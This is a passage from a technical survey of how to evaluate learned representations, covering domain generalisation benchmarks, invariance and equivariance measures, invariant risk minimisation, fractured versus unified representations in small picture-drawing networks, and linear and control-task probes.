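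Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the benchmarks are flawed because their shifted test sets do not change spurious correlations in a way that harms networks that use them. A good score therefore does not show robustness to such changes. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states that non-causal correlations must reverse or become much weaker for a test to be reliable. Benchmarks that reverse these correlations do not show a strong positive relationship between accuracy on unshifted data and accuracy on shifted data.

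Averaging can also hide a reversal. Suppose we test three networks on a shifted dataset in which 60% of the images are ordinary and 40% have a misleading background.

| Network | In distribution | Ordinary images | Misleading images | Whole shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 50% | 62% |
| B | 85% | 80% | 45% | 66% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 40% | 70% |

Accuracy on the whole test set rises in a perfectly straight line with in-distribution accuracy, although it falls on two fifths of the images. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches for such subsets in widely used benchmarks. In some cases, networks with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse on more than half of the shifted test set.

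This kind of search could also pick out mislabelled images, on which better networks would score lower because they give the right answer. The evidence is therefore stronger if the images in a subset have something recognisable in common, as Salaudeen and colleagues report theirs do.

If researchers dismissed every benchmark with a rising line as a bad test, no result could count as evidence that harmful reversals are uncommon. Miller and colleagues' lines are still informative about rebuilt test sets, later satellite images and other shifts of the kinds they measured, but they give little information about a hospital where the link between scanner and disease has reversed.

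A benchmark with a known reversal avoids this problem. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports results on three versions of Colored MNIST. Standard methods did well on the two versions where colour had a similar link with the label and badly on the third, where the link was reversed. Adding another version with a reversed link brought the worst score much closer to the typical one. Even one source that breaks the correlation can therefore greatly change what networks learn.

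When accuracy on shifted data falls as in-distribution accuracy rises, the more accurate networks do not necessarily have worse encoders. In Izmailov and colleagues' comparison, many Waterbirds networks scored around 20% on the worst group regardless of their average accuracy. After the researchers refitted the heads, worst-group accuracy rose roughly in line with in-distribution accuracy across networks, which means much of the failure came from how the original heads used the features.

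## Tests of invariance

Refitting a head shows what information an encoder contains, but not how its features respond when the input changes. Tests of invariance measure this directly. Researchers use "invariance" to mean either that an image's features stay the same when the input changes, such as when an object moves within the frame, or that the rule relating features to labels stays the same from one hospital or camera to the next. An encoder can have one property without the other. For example, a grass detector may give the same output wherever the grass appears, even if grass is a reliable sign of cows in one set of images and not in another.

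### How far the features move

The raw distance that features move means little, because multiplying every feature by ten also multiplies the distance by ten. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, normalise it for a network's output, and the same measure works for an encoder:

D = average of ‖φ(t(x)) − φ(x)‖² / average of ‖φ(x) − φ(z)‖²,

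where t is the transformation and x and z are different inputs.

Suppose an encoder gives a photograph of a cat the features (4, 0) and a photograph of a dog the features (0, 3). Shifting the photographs by one pixel changes these to (4, 1) and (1, 3). Each moves by a squared distance of 1, while the squared distance between the two original photographs is 16 + 9 = 25, so D is 1/25 = 0.04. D is 0 if the features are exactly invariant, and 1 if a shifted copy is typically as far from the original as a different picture is. An encoder that gives every image the same features does not score 0, because the denominator is also zero and D is undefined.

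A high score does not prove that the encoder has lost anything. Suppose it records the brightness of the left and right halves of an image. Mirroring the image changes (5, 2) to (2, 5), which is a large move, but swapping the two numbers back recovers the original. This property is called equivariance:

φ(t(x)) = M·φ(x),

with the same map M for every image. Invariance is the special case in which M changes nothing. A linear head can also turn equivariant features into an invariant score: here, adding the two numbers gives 7 for both images.

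*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) adds that M should be simple. An encoder that loses no information always has such a map, but the map may be too complicated for a linear head to use.

### Early measurements

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, scored one hidden unit at a time. They set each unit's threshold so that it fired on about 1% of random inputs. They then found the inputs that activated it most strongly and checked how often it kept firing when those inputs changed slightly, for example in neighbouring frames of a video. The score is

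firing rate on the changed inputs / firing rate on random inputs,

so a unit that fires on 20% of the changed inputs scores 0.20/0.01 = 20.

The networks had learned from unlabelled images. In a two-layer convolutional network, the score rose from 15.2 in the first layer to 23.0 in the second for sideways movement, and from 10.7 to 19.3 for rotation in depth. In networks without convolution, the score rose much less from one layer to the next.

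Goodfellow and colleagues averaged only the best 20% of units when they compared networks of different depths. They argued that a very useful representation might have some units for an object's identity and others for its position and orientation, and that a score should not penalise it for having the second kind. Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, object that the 2009 paper gives no method for choosing this percentage and does not justify the 1% firing rate.

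Lenc and Vedaldi tested equivariance in AlexNet by learning a map that corrects the features of a transformed image. The map moves each activation to its new place in the grid and then mixes the channels (the features computed at every location). They passed the corrected features through the rest of the network and measured its error on ImageNet, which was 43% for ordinary images.

| Change to the image | Error without correction | Corrected at layer 1 | Corrected at layer 5 | Invariant channels in layer 5 |
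|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | 44% | 43% | 44% | 99.6% |
| Vertical flip | 75% | 43% | 51% | 18.4% |
| Rotation by 90° | 75% | 44% | 53% | 21.9% |

The last column counts channels that needed almost no mixing. AlexNet was already nearly invariant to horizontal flips, which rarely change what an object looks like. It handled upside-down images badly, but a simple map in the first layer corrected this almost completely. Correction worked less well in the fifth layer, where the features were more specialised.

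### Shifts of one pixel

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) showed that shifting an image by one pixel can change a convolutional network's top prediction. Many researchers had assumed that small shifts would not affect predictions, because these networks apply the same filters everywhere in an image. Azulay and Weiss used 1,000 ImageNet photographs. When they cropped each photograph in the usual way and moved the crop by one pixel, ResNet-50's top prediction changed for 6% of the images in one public version of the network and 14% in another. When they shrank the photographs, placed them on a black background and moved them by one pixel, the rates were 20% and 29%.

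One cause is subsampling, which most such networks use to save computation. Suppose a feature responds at one position in a row, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the network keeps only the first, third and fifth positions. The result is (0, 1, 0), with a sum of 1. If the image shifts one pixel to the right, the row becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0), and subsampling leaves (0, 0, 0), with a sum of 0.

Blurring the activations before subsampling helps, but later non-linear layers can bring the problem back. Networks with this correction still changed their prediction about 15% of the time when the photographs were much smaller than those in training. Training on shifted images also helps, but mostly for images that resemble the training set. Azulay and Weiss found that predictions almost never changed for the most typical photographs but changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical.

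They also trained two small networks on CIFAR-10, one with subsampling and one without. Both were about 80% accurate, but only the network without subsampling was perfectly invariant to shifts.

Accuracy is more informative about another kind of invariance. Petrini and colleagues distorted images smoothly, as if stretching a rubber sheet, and separately added random noise of the same overall size. They divided the change in the network's output under distortion by the change under noise to get a ratio, R. Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the logarithms of R and test error was 0.97, with

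test error ≈ 0.2 × √R.

A network with an R of 0.01 would have an error of about 2%. The normalised measure D was much less closely related to test error than R, partly because the better networks were also more sensitive to noise. These results are good evidence that accurate networks learn to ignore distortions more than other changes of the same size, but they don't cover changes that are absent from the test set.

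### Newer architectures

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and have less built-in regularity than convolutional networks. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) describes them as more sensitive to small shifts than standard convolutional networks. Its redesigned transformer avoids the sampling problem and replaces the usual attention with a form that is equivariant to shifts, including shifts by a fraction of a pixel. The model's accuracy was competitive, and it was more robust to shifts chosen to cause errors than models of similar size.

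*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) scores equivariance and invariance separately. The equivariance score is the mean canonical correlation between the features of an image and those of a slightly rotated, shifted and rescaled copy. The invariance score also requires the matching information to stay at the same positions in the grid. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Network trained on ImageNet | Equivariance, first layer measured | Equivariance, last layer | Invariance, last layer |
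|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.03–0.06 |

These figures do not show that the transformer's final representation is less invariant, because the score measures the separate patches and leaves out the "class token", the vector that many transformers pass to the head. For ResNet-101, the score likewise measures the grid before the network averages it into φ(x).

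Lin and colleagues' training experiment is easier to interpret because the architecture stays the same. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with and without transformed copies of the images. In the deepest layers, adding the copies raised invariance from about 0.28 to 0.41 and equivariance from about 0.45 to 0.62. A network can therefore become more invariant to a transformation without losing information about it.

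Large encoders trained on captions or unlabelled images are not fully invariant either. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the features of original and rotated images in CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. In all four, similarity fell as the angle increased, most steeply in DINOv2. But cosine similarity alone is a poor way to rank them, because an encoder that gives all images similar features will score well. This is why D divides by the distance between different images.

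### When more invariance is worse

A network can also ignore changes that matter. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) with a network whose computation they could run backwards exactly. They split its final output into the class scores, s, and everything else, n. They then combined the scores of one image with the remainder of another and ran the network in reverse:

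new image = F⁻¹(s from image A, n from image B).

The new image looked like B, but the network gave it exactly the same class scores as A. The scores were therefore invariant to changes that turned one object into another. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this partly to cross-entropy, which favours scores that predict the label, even if they depend on only some of the evidence for it. The information about B's class was still in n, so the network as a whole had not lost it. An ordinary encoder is not exactly invertible, so it may discard such information.

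Engineers can also remove useful information deliberately. If they randomly recolour photographs while training a network to recognise fruit, the network learns to ignore colour. Its encoder may then be a poor choice for telling ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. Xiao and colleagues made this argument in 2020 about encoders trained without labels, with the example of telling red cars from yellow ones. They proposed learning several sets of features, each sensitive to a different kind of change.

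*Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) trains the final representation to be invariant and adds a penalty that encourages equivariance in an earlier layer. The penalty gave the best results on later tasks when applied to an intermediate layer, the third block of a small vision transformer, and was less effective when applied earlier or at the end.

But some invariance that costs accuracy is useful. In adversarial training, each step first looks for the small change to an image that most increases the loss, then trains the network on the altered image:

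minimise over φ and W: average of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y)].

*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compares adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones on 12 transfer datasets. With ε = 3, adversarial training reduced a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 75.8% to 62.8%. Yet the adversarially trained networks often transferred better, both with frozen encoders and after fine-tuning. The best ε varied with the dataset.

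This result resembles Kornblith and colleagues' comparison of losses, in which lower class separation was associated with better transfer, but here the differences in ImageNet accuracy were much larger. Accuracy still mattered, because Salman and colleagues found that among equally robust networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better. The kind of invariance mattered too, since their adversarially trained networks transferred better than networks trained to ignore texture.

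### A rule that holds across environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, concerns the rule from features to labels. It needs training data from several environments, such as different hospitals. If R_e is the average loss in environment e, the objective is

minimise over φ and W: Σ_e R_e(W·φ)
subject to: W is the best possible head for φ in every environment.

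Colored MNIST illustrates the condition. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. If a network uses only colour, its best score for the label that colour indicates is the log odds that this label is correct, which is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the first environment and log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the second, so no single head is best in both. Shape indicates the correct label 75% of the time in both environments, so a network that uses only shape has the same best score in each, log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10, and can use the same head.

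Checking the condition exactly would mean refitting a head in every environment each time the encoder changed. The practical version avoids this by letting φ produce the final score itself. It multiplies that score by a number w, fixed at 1, and asks whether changing w would reduce the loss in any environment. If w = 1 is the best choice, the derivative there is zero, so the method penalises its square:

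minimise over φ: Σ_e [R_e(φ) + λ × (dR_e(w·φ)/dw at w = 1)²].

The table applies this formula to the ideal shape and colour classifiers for the pooled training data.

| Features used | Sum of losses | Sum of squared derivatives | Objective with λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 1.125 | 0 | 1.12 |
| Colour only | 0.845 | 0.0150 | 2.35 |
| Both | 0.709 | 0.0067 | 1.37 |

Ordinary training corresponds to λ = 0, which favours using both features. With λ = 100, using shape alone gives the lowest objective of the three.

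In Arjovsky and colleagues' experiment, ERM was right on 87.4% of the training images and 17.1% of the test images, where the colour association was reversed. IRM was right on 70.8% and 66.9% respectively. A network trained by ERM on greyscale images reached 73.0% at test, so IRM came fairly close to what was possible without colour. However, the experiment tested only the final score, so it did not establish whether the earlier layers had stopped representing colour.

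### Objections to invariant risk minimisation

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski argued in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) that IRM needs more environments than spurious features. Suppose two spurious features each equal the label (+1 or −1) times some strength, plus independent noise of equal variance. Their strengths are 1 and 3 in one hospital and 3 and 1 in another. Each feature's link to the label changes between hospitals, but their sum has a strength of 4 in both. The sum would therefore count as invariant under IRM, and the model would use it because it lowers the loss. At a third hospital with strengths of −1 and −3, the sum would point to the wrong label.

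Adding a training hospital with strengths of 1 and 1 would expose the problem, because the sum would have a strength of only 2 there. But a real encoder may have hundreds of spurious features, and few datasets have hundreds of environments. For non-linear encoders, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a solution that nearly satisfies the practical penalty in training but behaves like ERM in environments that differ enough from the training ones.

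The practical penalty measures only whether rescaling the score would help, which is a much weaker requirement than having the best possible head. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that the method can therefore produce a rule that does worse than ERM in new environments, even in problems very similar to Colored MNIST.

The need for so many environments may come from this method rather than from the goal. In 2021, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed a different algorithm that repeatedly matches the distribution of features across environments. Under their assumptions, the number of environments it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious features.

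Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz pointed out that engineers must choose the settings of methods such as IRM, including λ, without data from the new environment. In their version of Colored MNIST, which holds out each of three environments in turn, ERM averaged 51.5% accuracy and IRM 52.0% when they chose the settings using only the training environments. When they used data from the held-out environment, ERM reached 57.8% and IRM 67.7%. IRM can therefore find a better rule, but engineers can't tell from the training data which settings produce it.

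### Domain generalisation in 2025 and 2026

IRM is a method for domain generalisation, which aims to train models that work in environments missing from the training data. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) groups it with methods that align features across environments. Many of these methods make the distribution of φ(x) the same in every environment, whereas IRM requires only that the same rule predict the label from φ(x). If one hospital has a larger share of sick patients than another, a good encoder's features should be distributed differently at the two hospitals, and forcing the distributions to match could remove information about the disease.

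Carefully tuned ERM is still hard to beat. PACS, a common benchmark, contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, and models are tested on each style after training on the other three. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists average accuracies of 85.5% for ERM, 83.5% for IRM and 86.2% for CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across environments. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a finding that no algorithm in DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's collection of benchmarks, beat ERM by more than 1%. It also cites a 2025 result in which ERM++, a more thoroughly tuned version of ERM, outperformed all recent specialised methods on DomainBed.

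Smartphone motion data give similar results. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compared training objectives in two settings and found none that was significantly better than ERM overall. In one setting, several were significantly worse, and the largest average gain, 0.8 percentage points with ERM++, was not statistically significant. ERM++ did help some architectures in that setting by about two points.

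These comparisons support ERM as a default, but they do not show that it handles every shift. If the benchmarks do not reverse spurious correlations, as Salaudeen and colleagues argue, methods designed for such reversals have little chance to show an advantage. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives a simple case where ERM selects the wrong rule. One rule has an error of 30% in every environment, while another has 0% in half of them and 50% in the rest. ERM selects the second because its average error is 25%, although its worst error is much higher.

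Other recent theory studies what is achievable. *Rural Readiness* (2026) points out that without any data from the new environment, a useful guarantee on accuracy there is not always possible. The paper aims instead to compete with a benchmark set of classifiers that have low error in every training environment. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* considers cases where the correct rule changes between environments. It proves that pooled ERM is then suboptimal and that a model which uses information about the environment can do better. In those cases, the right approach is to adapt the rule to each environment rather than look for an invariant one.

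## Inspecting every hidden unit of small networks

Tests of invariance cover only the changes that researchers think of applying, and only on a sample of images. A network whose only input is a position in a picture is simple enough to inspect completely. The position paper *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025; revised October 2026) uses such networks to challenge the assumption that better performance implies better internal representations. Its first author, Akarsh Kumar, is not the Kumar who led the fine-tuning study. The paper uses "representation" to mean all the hidden layers, not only the last.

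### Networks that draw one picture

Each network takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour:

(x, y, d, 1) → (hue, saturation, brightness),

where d is proportional to the distance from the centre. Running the network at all 65,536 positions on a 256 by 256 grid draws a picture. Recording one hidden unit's activation at the same positions gives a picture of everything that unit does on the grid.

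Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and selected one or more as parents. An algorithm called NEAT then produced new pictures by randomly changing the weights of the parents' networks and sometimes adding units or connections. Visitors could publish a result for others to continue from. The site set no target picture.

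For comparison, Kumar and colleagues rewrote each evolved network as an ordinary layered network that computes exactly the same function. They then reset the layered network's weights to random values and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce the evolved picture. The reproduced pictures look the same as the originals.

### Fractured entangled and unified factored representations

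Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured when separate parts of the network handle what should be a single concept, and entangled when changing one thing also changes others that should be independent of it. For example, an image generator's representation would be entangled if the units that control hair colour also altered the leaves in the background. In a unified factored representation, the network encodes each regularity once, reuses it wherever it applies, and keeps independent properties separate. The fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce representations that are fractured and entangled.

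Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, illustrate the idea with the function y = |x|. A network can compute it in either of these ways, where ReLU(x) is x for positive inputs and 0 otherwise:

unified: k × [ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)]
fractured: k₁ × ReLU(x) + k₂ × ReLU(−x).

When every k equals 1, the outputs are identical. Raising k to 1.2 makes both sides steeper, while raising k₁ to 1.2 changes only the right side, which breaks the symmetry.

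The right way to unify the data can also be ambiguous. Lehman and Stanley point out that |x| also matches part of a repeating triangle wave between −1 and 1. A network built around the wave would be equally orderly but give different outputs outside that range, and the training data don't determine which outputs are correct.

### The butterfly and the weight sweeps

In the Picbreeder network that draws one of the evolved pictures, a butterfly, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and later units build on it. A single unit can create this symmetry. For example, a unit that computes 2e^(−x²) − 1 outputs 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, so anything computed from that unit alone is the same on both sides. The network trained by gradient descent could use the same types of unit, but it encoded the two wings separately, and many of its units show fine, irregular patterns that do not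 resemble a butterfly.

In a weight sweep, the researchers gradually change one weight, keep the others fixed and redraw the picture at each step. Sweeps of the evolved butterfly network changed the butterfly in recognisable ways and kept its wings symmetrical, while sweeps of the trained copy often distorted the picture and broke the symmetry. In an evolved network that draws an apple, changing one weight swings the stem from side to side without affecting the rest.

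Because rotating a layer's features can hide their structure without changing the output, Kumar and colleagues also checked for order along directions other than single units. They redrew the trained skull network's features along their principal components, the directions in which the features vary most. The result was slightly more orderly but still far from the evolved network. Sweeping the weights along random directions preserved symmetry in the evolved networks' pictures but distorted the trained networks' pictures. Networks trained with only ReLU units still had irregular features. These checks make it unlikely that the choice of coordinates explains the difference.

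### What the comparison leaves open

The butterfly network is trained on every pixel of the picture, so no pixels are left to test generalisation. For reproducing this one picture, the trained copy works as well as the evolved network. The sweeps suggest that the evolved network would be easier to adapt, but they do not measure how well either network learns a new task.

The two kinds of network also received different information. Picbreeder's visitors repeatedly saw what happened when a network's weights changed and chose the results they liked, so in effect they were selecting for good weight sweeps. Gradient descent had only one finished butterfly image to fit, with no examples of how the wings might vary. The comparison therefore shows that better-organised networks exist, but it does not establish that gradient descent caused the disorder.

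Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the cause is unsettled. They cite a 2011 study by Woolley and Stanley in which NEAT, given Picbreeder images as fixed targets, produced networks with more units and connections than the original networks. Their result suggests that having a fixed target matters as well as the algorithm, but a network's size is only indirect evidence of how it is organised.

The wiring matters too. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept an evolved network's sparse wiring, gave its weights new random values and trained them by gradient descent. Some of the resulting features were symmetrical. In another experiment, they repeatedly removed units that behaved almost like others in the same layer and retrained the network. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its features more orderly.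 The method worked best at a particular depth for each picture, and adding or removing a few layers made the results worse. Gradient descent can therefore find partly organised solutions, at least in some architectures.

Kumar and colleagues judged regularity mainly by eye, and chose which sweeps to print. They say that they tried to show both methods at their best while keeping the examples representative, and they published all the sweeps. Do and colleagues replaced the human judge with a vision-language model, which decides whether the picture still shows, say, a skull after a small change to one weight. Their score is

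number of weights that pass / number of non-zero weights.

Three standard pruning methods scored 0 on the skull, butterfly and apple, while removing similar units gave scores above 0 on all three. But a weight also passes if changing it has no visible effect, so the score does not distinguish useful control from insensitivity. The score also depends on the scale of the weights. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights into a unit and halving those out of it leaves the output unchanged, but a fixed change to an outgoing weight then has twice the effect.

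### Whether unified networks forget less

Lehman and Stanley use a behavioural test. They fine-tune a network on part of its input range towards a variation, such as a steeper version of |x|, then fine-tune it back to the original on the same part. After many cycles, they measure how much the network's output has worsened on the rest of the range. Unified networks, which they built by hand for |x| and took from Picbreeder for images, forgot substantially less than networks trained from scratch. Adding a loss that copied the unified representations into new networks also reduced forgetting, which is evidence that the representation itself matters, regardless of how it was first produced.

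However, they chose variations that suited the unified networks. They report that incompatible changes or overly large compatible ones can break a unified representation. The test also seems to detect entanglement better than fracture. For example, the fractured formula for |x| would pass it perfectly. ReLU(−x) is zero whenever x is positive, so fine-tuning on positive inputs never changes k₂.

### Training networks to have regular representations

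In *Are UFOs Real?* (November 2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues try to produce such representations with gradient descent. Lehman and Stanley co-wrote both this paper and the original position paper, so it is not an independent test of the hypothesis.

Their method adds a second network, which they call a unified factored organizer (UFO). It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Each training step works as follows:

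1. Record the main network's activations on a batch of examples, and rescale them to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The main network then cannot reduce the reconstruction error just by shrinking its activations.
2. Pass the activations through the autoencoder and measure the average squared reconstruction error.
3. Keep the autoencoder fixed and update the main network to reduce

task loss + λ × reconstruction error.

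4. Keep the main network fixed and update the autoencoder, using only the activations that it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it might learn to accommodate the irregular ones.

In one version for the butterfly, the autoencoder compresses each hidden unit's picture of 65,536 activations into two numbers, aided by labels for the unit's layer and type. Another version compresses all the activations in a layer at a single pixel into four numbers. In the successful examples, both versions produced units that look more regular and often more symmetrical than those from ordinary training. The results varied with the random seed, and both networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

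More regular pictures do not necessarily mean that the representation is unified or factored. Sheppard and colleagues note that the first version produced many redundant units, whereas a unified representation should encode each regularity once. The penalty does not directly reward symmetry either. If every unit had the same lopsided pattern, the autoencoder could store that pattern in its weights and reconstruct every unit well.

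### Faster generalisation in modular arithmetic

Sheppard and colleagues also tested the method on a task with held-out examples, division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap around to 0 after 96, so 3/2 is 50 because 50 × 2 = 100, which wraps around to 3. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of the 97 × 96 = 9,312 possible problems and tested it on the other half.

Small transformers often show "grokking" on such tasks, meaning they fit the training problems long before they can solve new ones. In one run with weight decay, the transformer fitted the training set in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to generalise. The researchers counted the steps until accuracy on held-out problems first reached 99%, checking every 1,000 steps. The table gives medians over eight random seeds. An attention weight controls how much the transformer uses one position in the sequence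 when processing another.

| What the autoencoder compresses | Steps with weight decay | Runs that generalised | Steps without weight decay | Runs that generalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No autoencoder | 98,000 | 8 of 8 | 1,255,000 | 8 of 8 |
| One attention weight across problems | 8,000 | 8 of 8 | 11,000 | 6 of 8 |
| A layer's attention weights on one problem | 13,000 | 8 of 8 | 16,000 | 8 of 8 |
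| One hidden unit across problems | 48,000 | 7 of 8 | No median | 1 of 8 |
| A layer's hidden units on one problem | 31,000 | 8 of 8 | 66,000 | 8 of 8 |

The fastest version was 12.25 times as fast as weight decay alone. When neither used weight decay, it was about 114 times as fast as ordinary training, but two of its eight runs failed to generalise within four million steps. Compressing a whole layer's attention weights was somewhat slower but worked in every run.

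The 12-fold figure depends on the baseline. The researchers tuned the autoencoder's settings by trial and error but fixed weight decay at 0.03, partly because the transformer then generalised reliably after about 100,000 steps. A different weight decay might have narrowed the gap. The figures also include only the transformer's training steps, not the computation the autoencoder needs. The fastest version's autoencoder has about 2.4 million weights, because it needs an input and an output for every possible problem.

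An autoencoder with fixed random weights also helped in some cases. When it compressed a whole layer's attention weights, the median fell from 98,000 steps to 33,000, compared with 13,000 for the trained autoencoder. Some of the benefit may therefore come from forcing activations into fewer dimensions, which doesn't require a learned model of regularity.

These results are good evidence that constraining hidden activations can speed up generalisation on this task. They do not show that held-out accuracy misses poor representations. Before a transformer generalises, its training accuracy is nearly perfect but its accuracy on held-out problems is close to zero, so an ordinary test set is enough to detect the problem.

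### Evidence from transformers

Kumar and colleagues suggest that large language models may also have fractured representations. In three trials of each question, GPT-3 always added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers correctly but always counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. The researchers say it may have learned a single way of counting, or enough separate ways to cover these cases. GPT-4's answers alone are not enough to tell which is true, so it remains a conjecture that the findings from small picture networks extend to large models.

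In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, Thomas (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that ordinary training systematically produces fractured, entangled representations, but leaves experiments to future work. Training does not necessarily favour such representations just because they are possible.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) found evidence of the opposite tendency. They ran five hidden processes in parallel, each producing one symbol at a time, and combined each set of five symbols into one of 432 tokens. They trained a transformer on the tokens alone to predict the next one.

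To predict well, the network had to track what the past tokens implied about each process. Tracking the processes separately takes two numbers per process, or 5 × 2 = 10 in total, while representing all their combined states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. After training, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, compared with the 135 expected for a combined representation. Each process had its own set of directions, at right angles to the others. Larger transformers with room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results, so a shortage of dimensions does not explain why the network represented the processes separately.

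The researchers then made the processes in the data depend on each other, so that treating them separately made predictions worse. Early in training, the transformers still tended towards the factored form. Later they used more dimensions, which improved their predictions.

This finding is evidence against the broad claim that gradient descent always entangles independent factors, but it does not contradict the butterfly result. The five processes varied independently across many training sequences, which gave the transformer evidence of what to separate. A single butterfly gives evidence of symmetry but not of how wing size or colour could vary. The studies also measure different properties. Shai and colleagues examine whether activations occupy separate directions, while Kumar and colleagues also want a network to reuse one mechanism wherever the same rule applies. A transformer could represent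 two processes in separate directions and still track them with duplicate mechanisms.

Kumar and colleagues propose an experiment that would bring the two settings closer together. Researchers would train one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight or more, with an extra input to select which skull to draw. If the network began to share a representation of symmetry as the number of skulls grew, more varied data would be at least part of the remedy. Researchers could also hold back half of one skull and test whether the network completed it correctly.

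## Measures that use labels: probes, learning curves and transfer scores

When labels for a new task exist, researchers can score an encoder by how well its features predict them. Judging hidden units by eye is impractical for an encoder with thousands of features, and a unit that looks regular may still be useless for the new task.

### Linear and nearest-neighbour probes

A linear probe scores each class with A·φ(x) + b, where φ(x) is the vector of frozen features, so its accuracy measures how well weighted sums of those features predict the label. Last-layer retraining is the special case of training the probe on balanced data to predict the original label.

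A probe can score low even when the representation contains the information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes probes on a language model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes were 62–75% accurate at telling black stones from white ones, but 99% accurate at telling the current player's stones from the opponent's. To identify a stone's colour, a probe has to combine whether the stone belongs to the current player with which colour is to move. This combination is an exclusive-or, which no linear probe can compute.

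A nearest-neighbour probe gives each new example the most common label among the k training examples with the closest features. It has no weights to train, and it scores higher when the encoder places examples of the same class near each other. Its score also depends on the scale of each feature. Suppose φ(x) contains the shape, coded as +1 or −1, and an irrelevant brightness between 0 and 100. A linear probe can give brightness a weight of zero, but an image's nearest neighbours will mostly be images of similar brightness. Dividing the brightness by 1,000 would fix the problem without adding any information.

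The two probes can therefore rank encoders differently. In 2021, Caron and colleagues tested vision transformers trained on ImageNet without labels. The larger of two networks scored higher with a linear probe (80.1% to 79.7%), but the smaller scored higher with a nearest-neighbour probe (78.3% to 77.4%).

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with enough capacity can learn a task largely by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with features from ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they drew one random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word occurred. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Their measure is

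selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised the probe's accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the random one. The resulting 97.3% on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo's features, because a probe that memorises this well could have learned much of the task from the labels.

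Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because it can identify each word more easily there.

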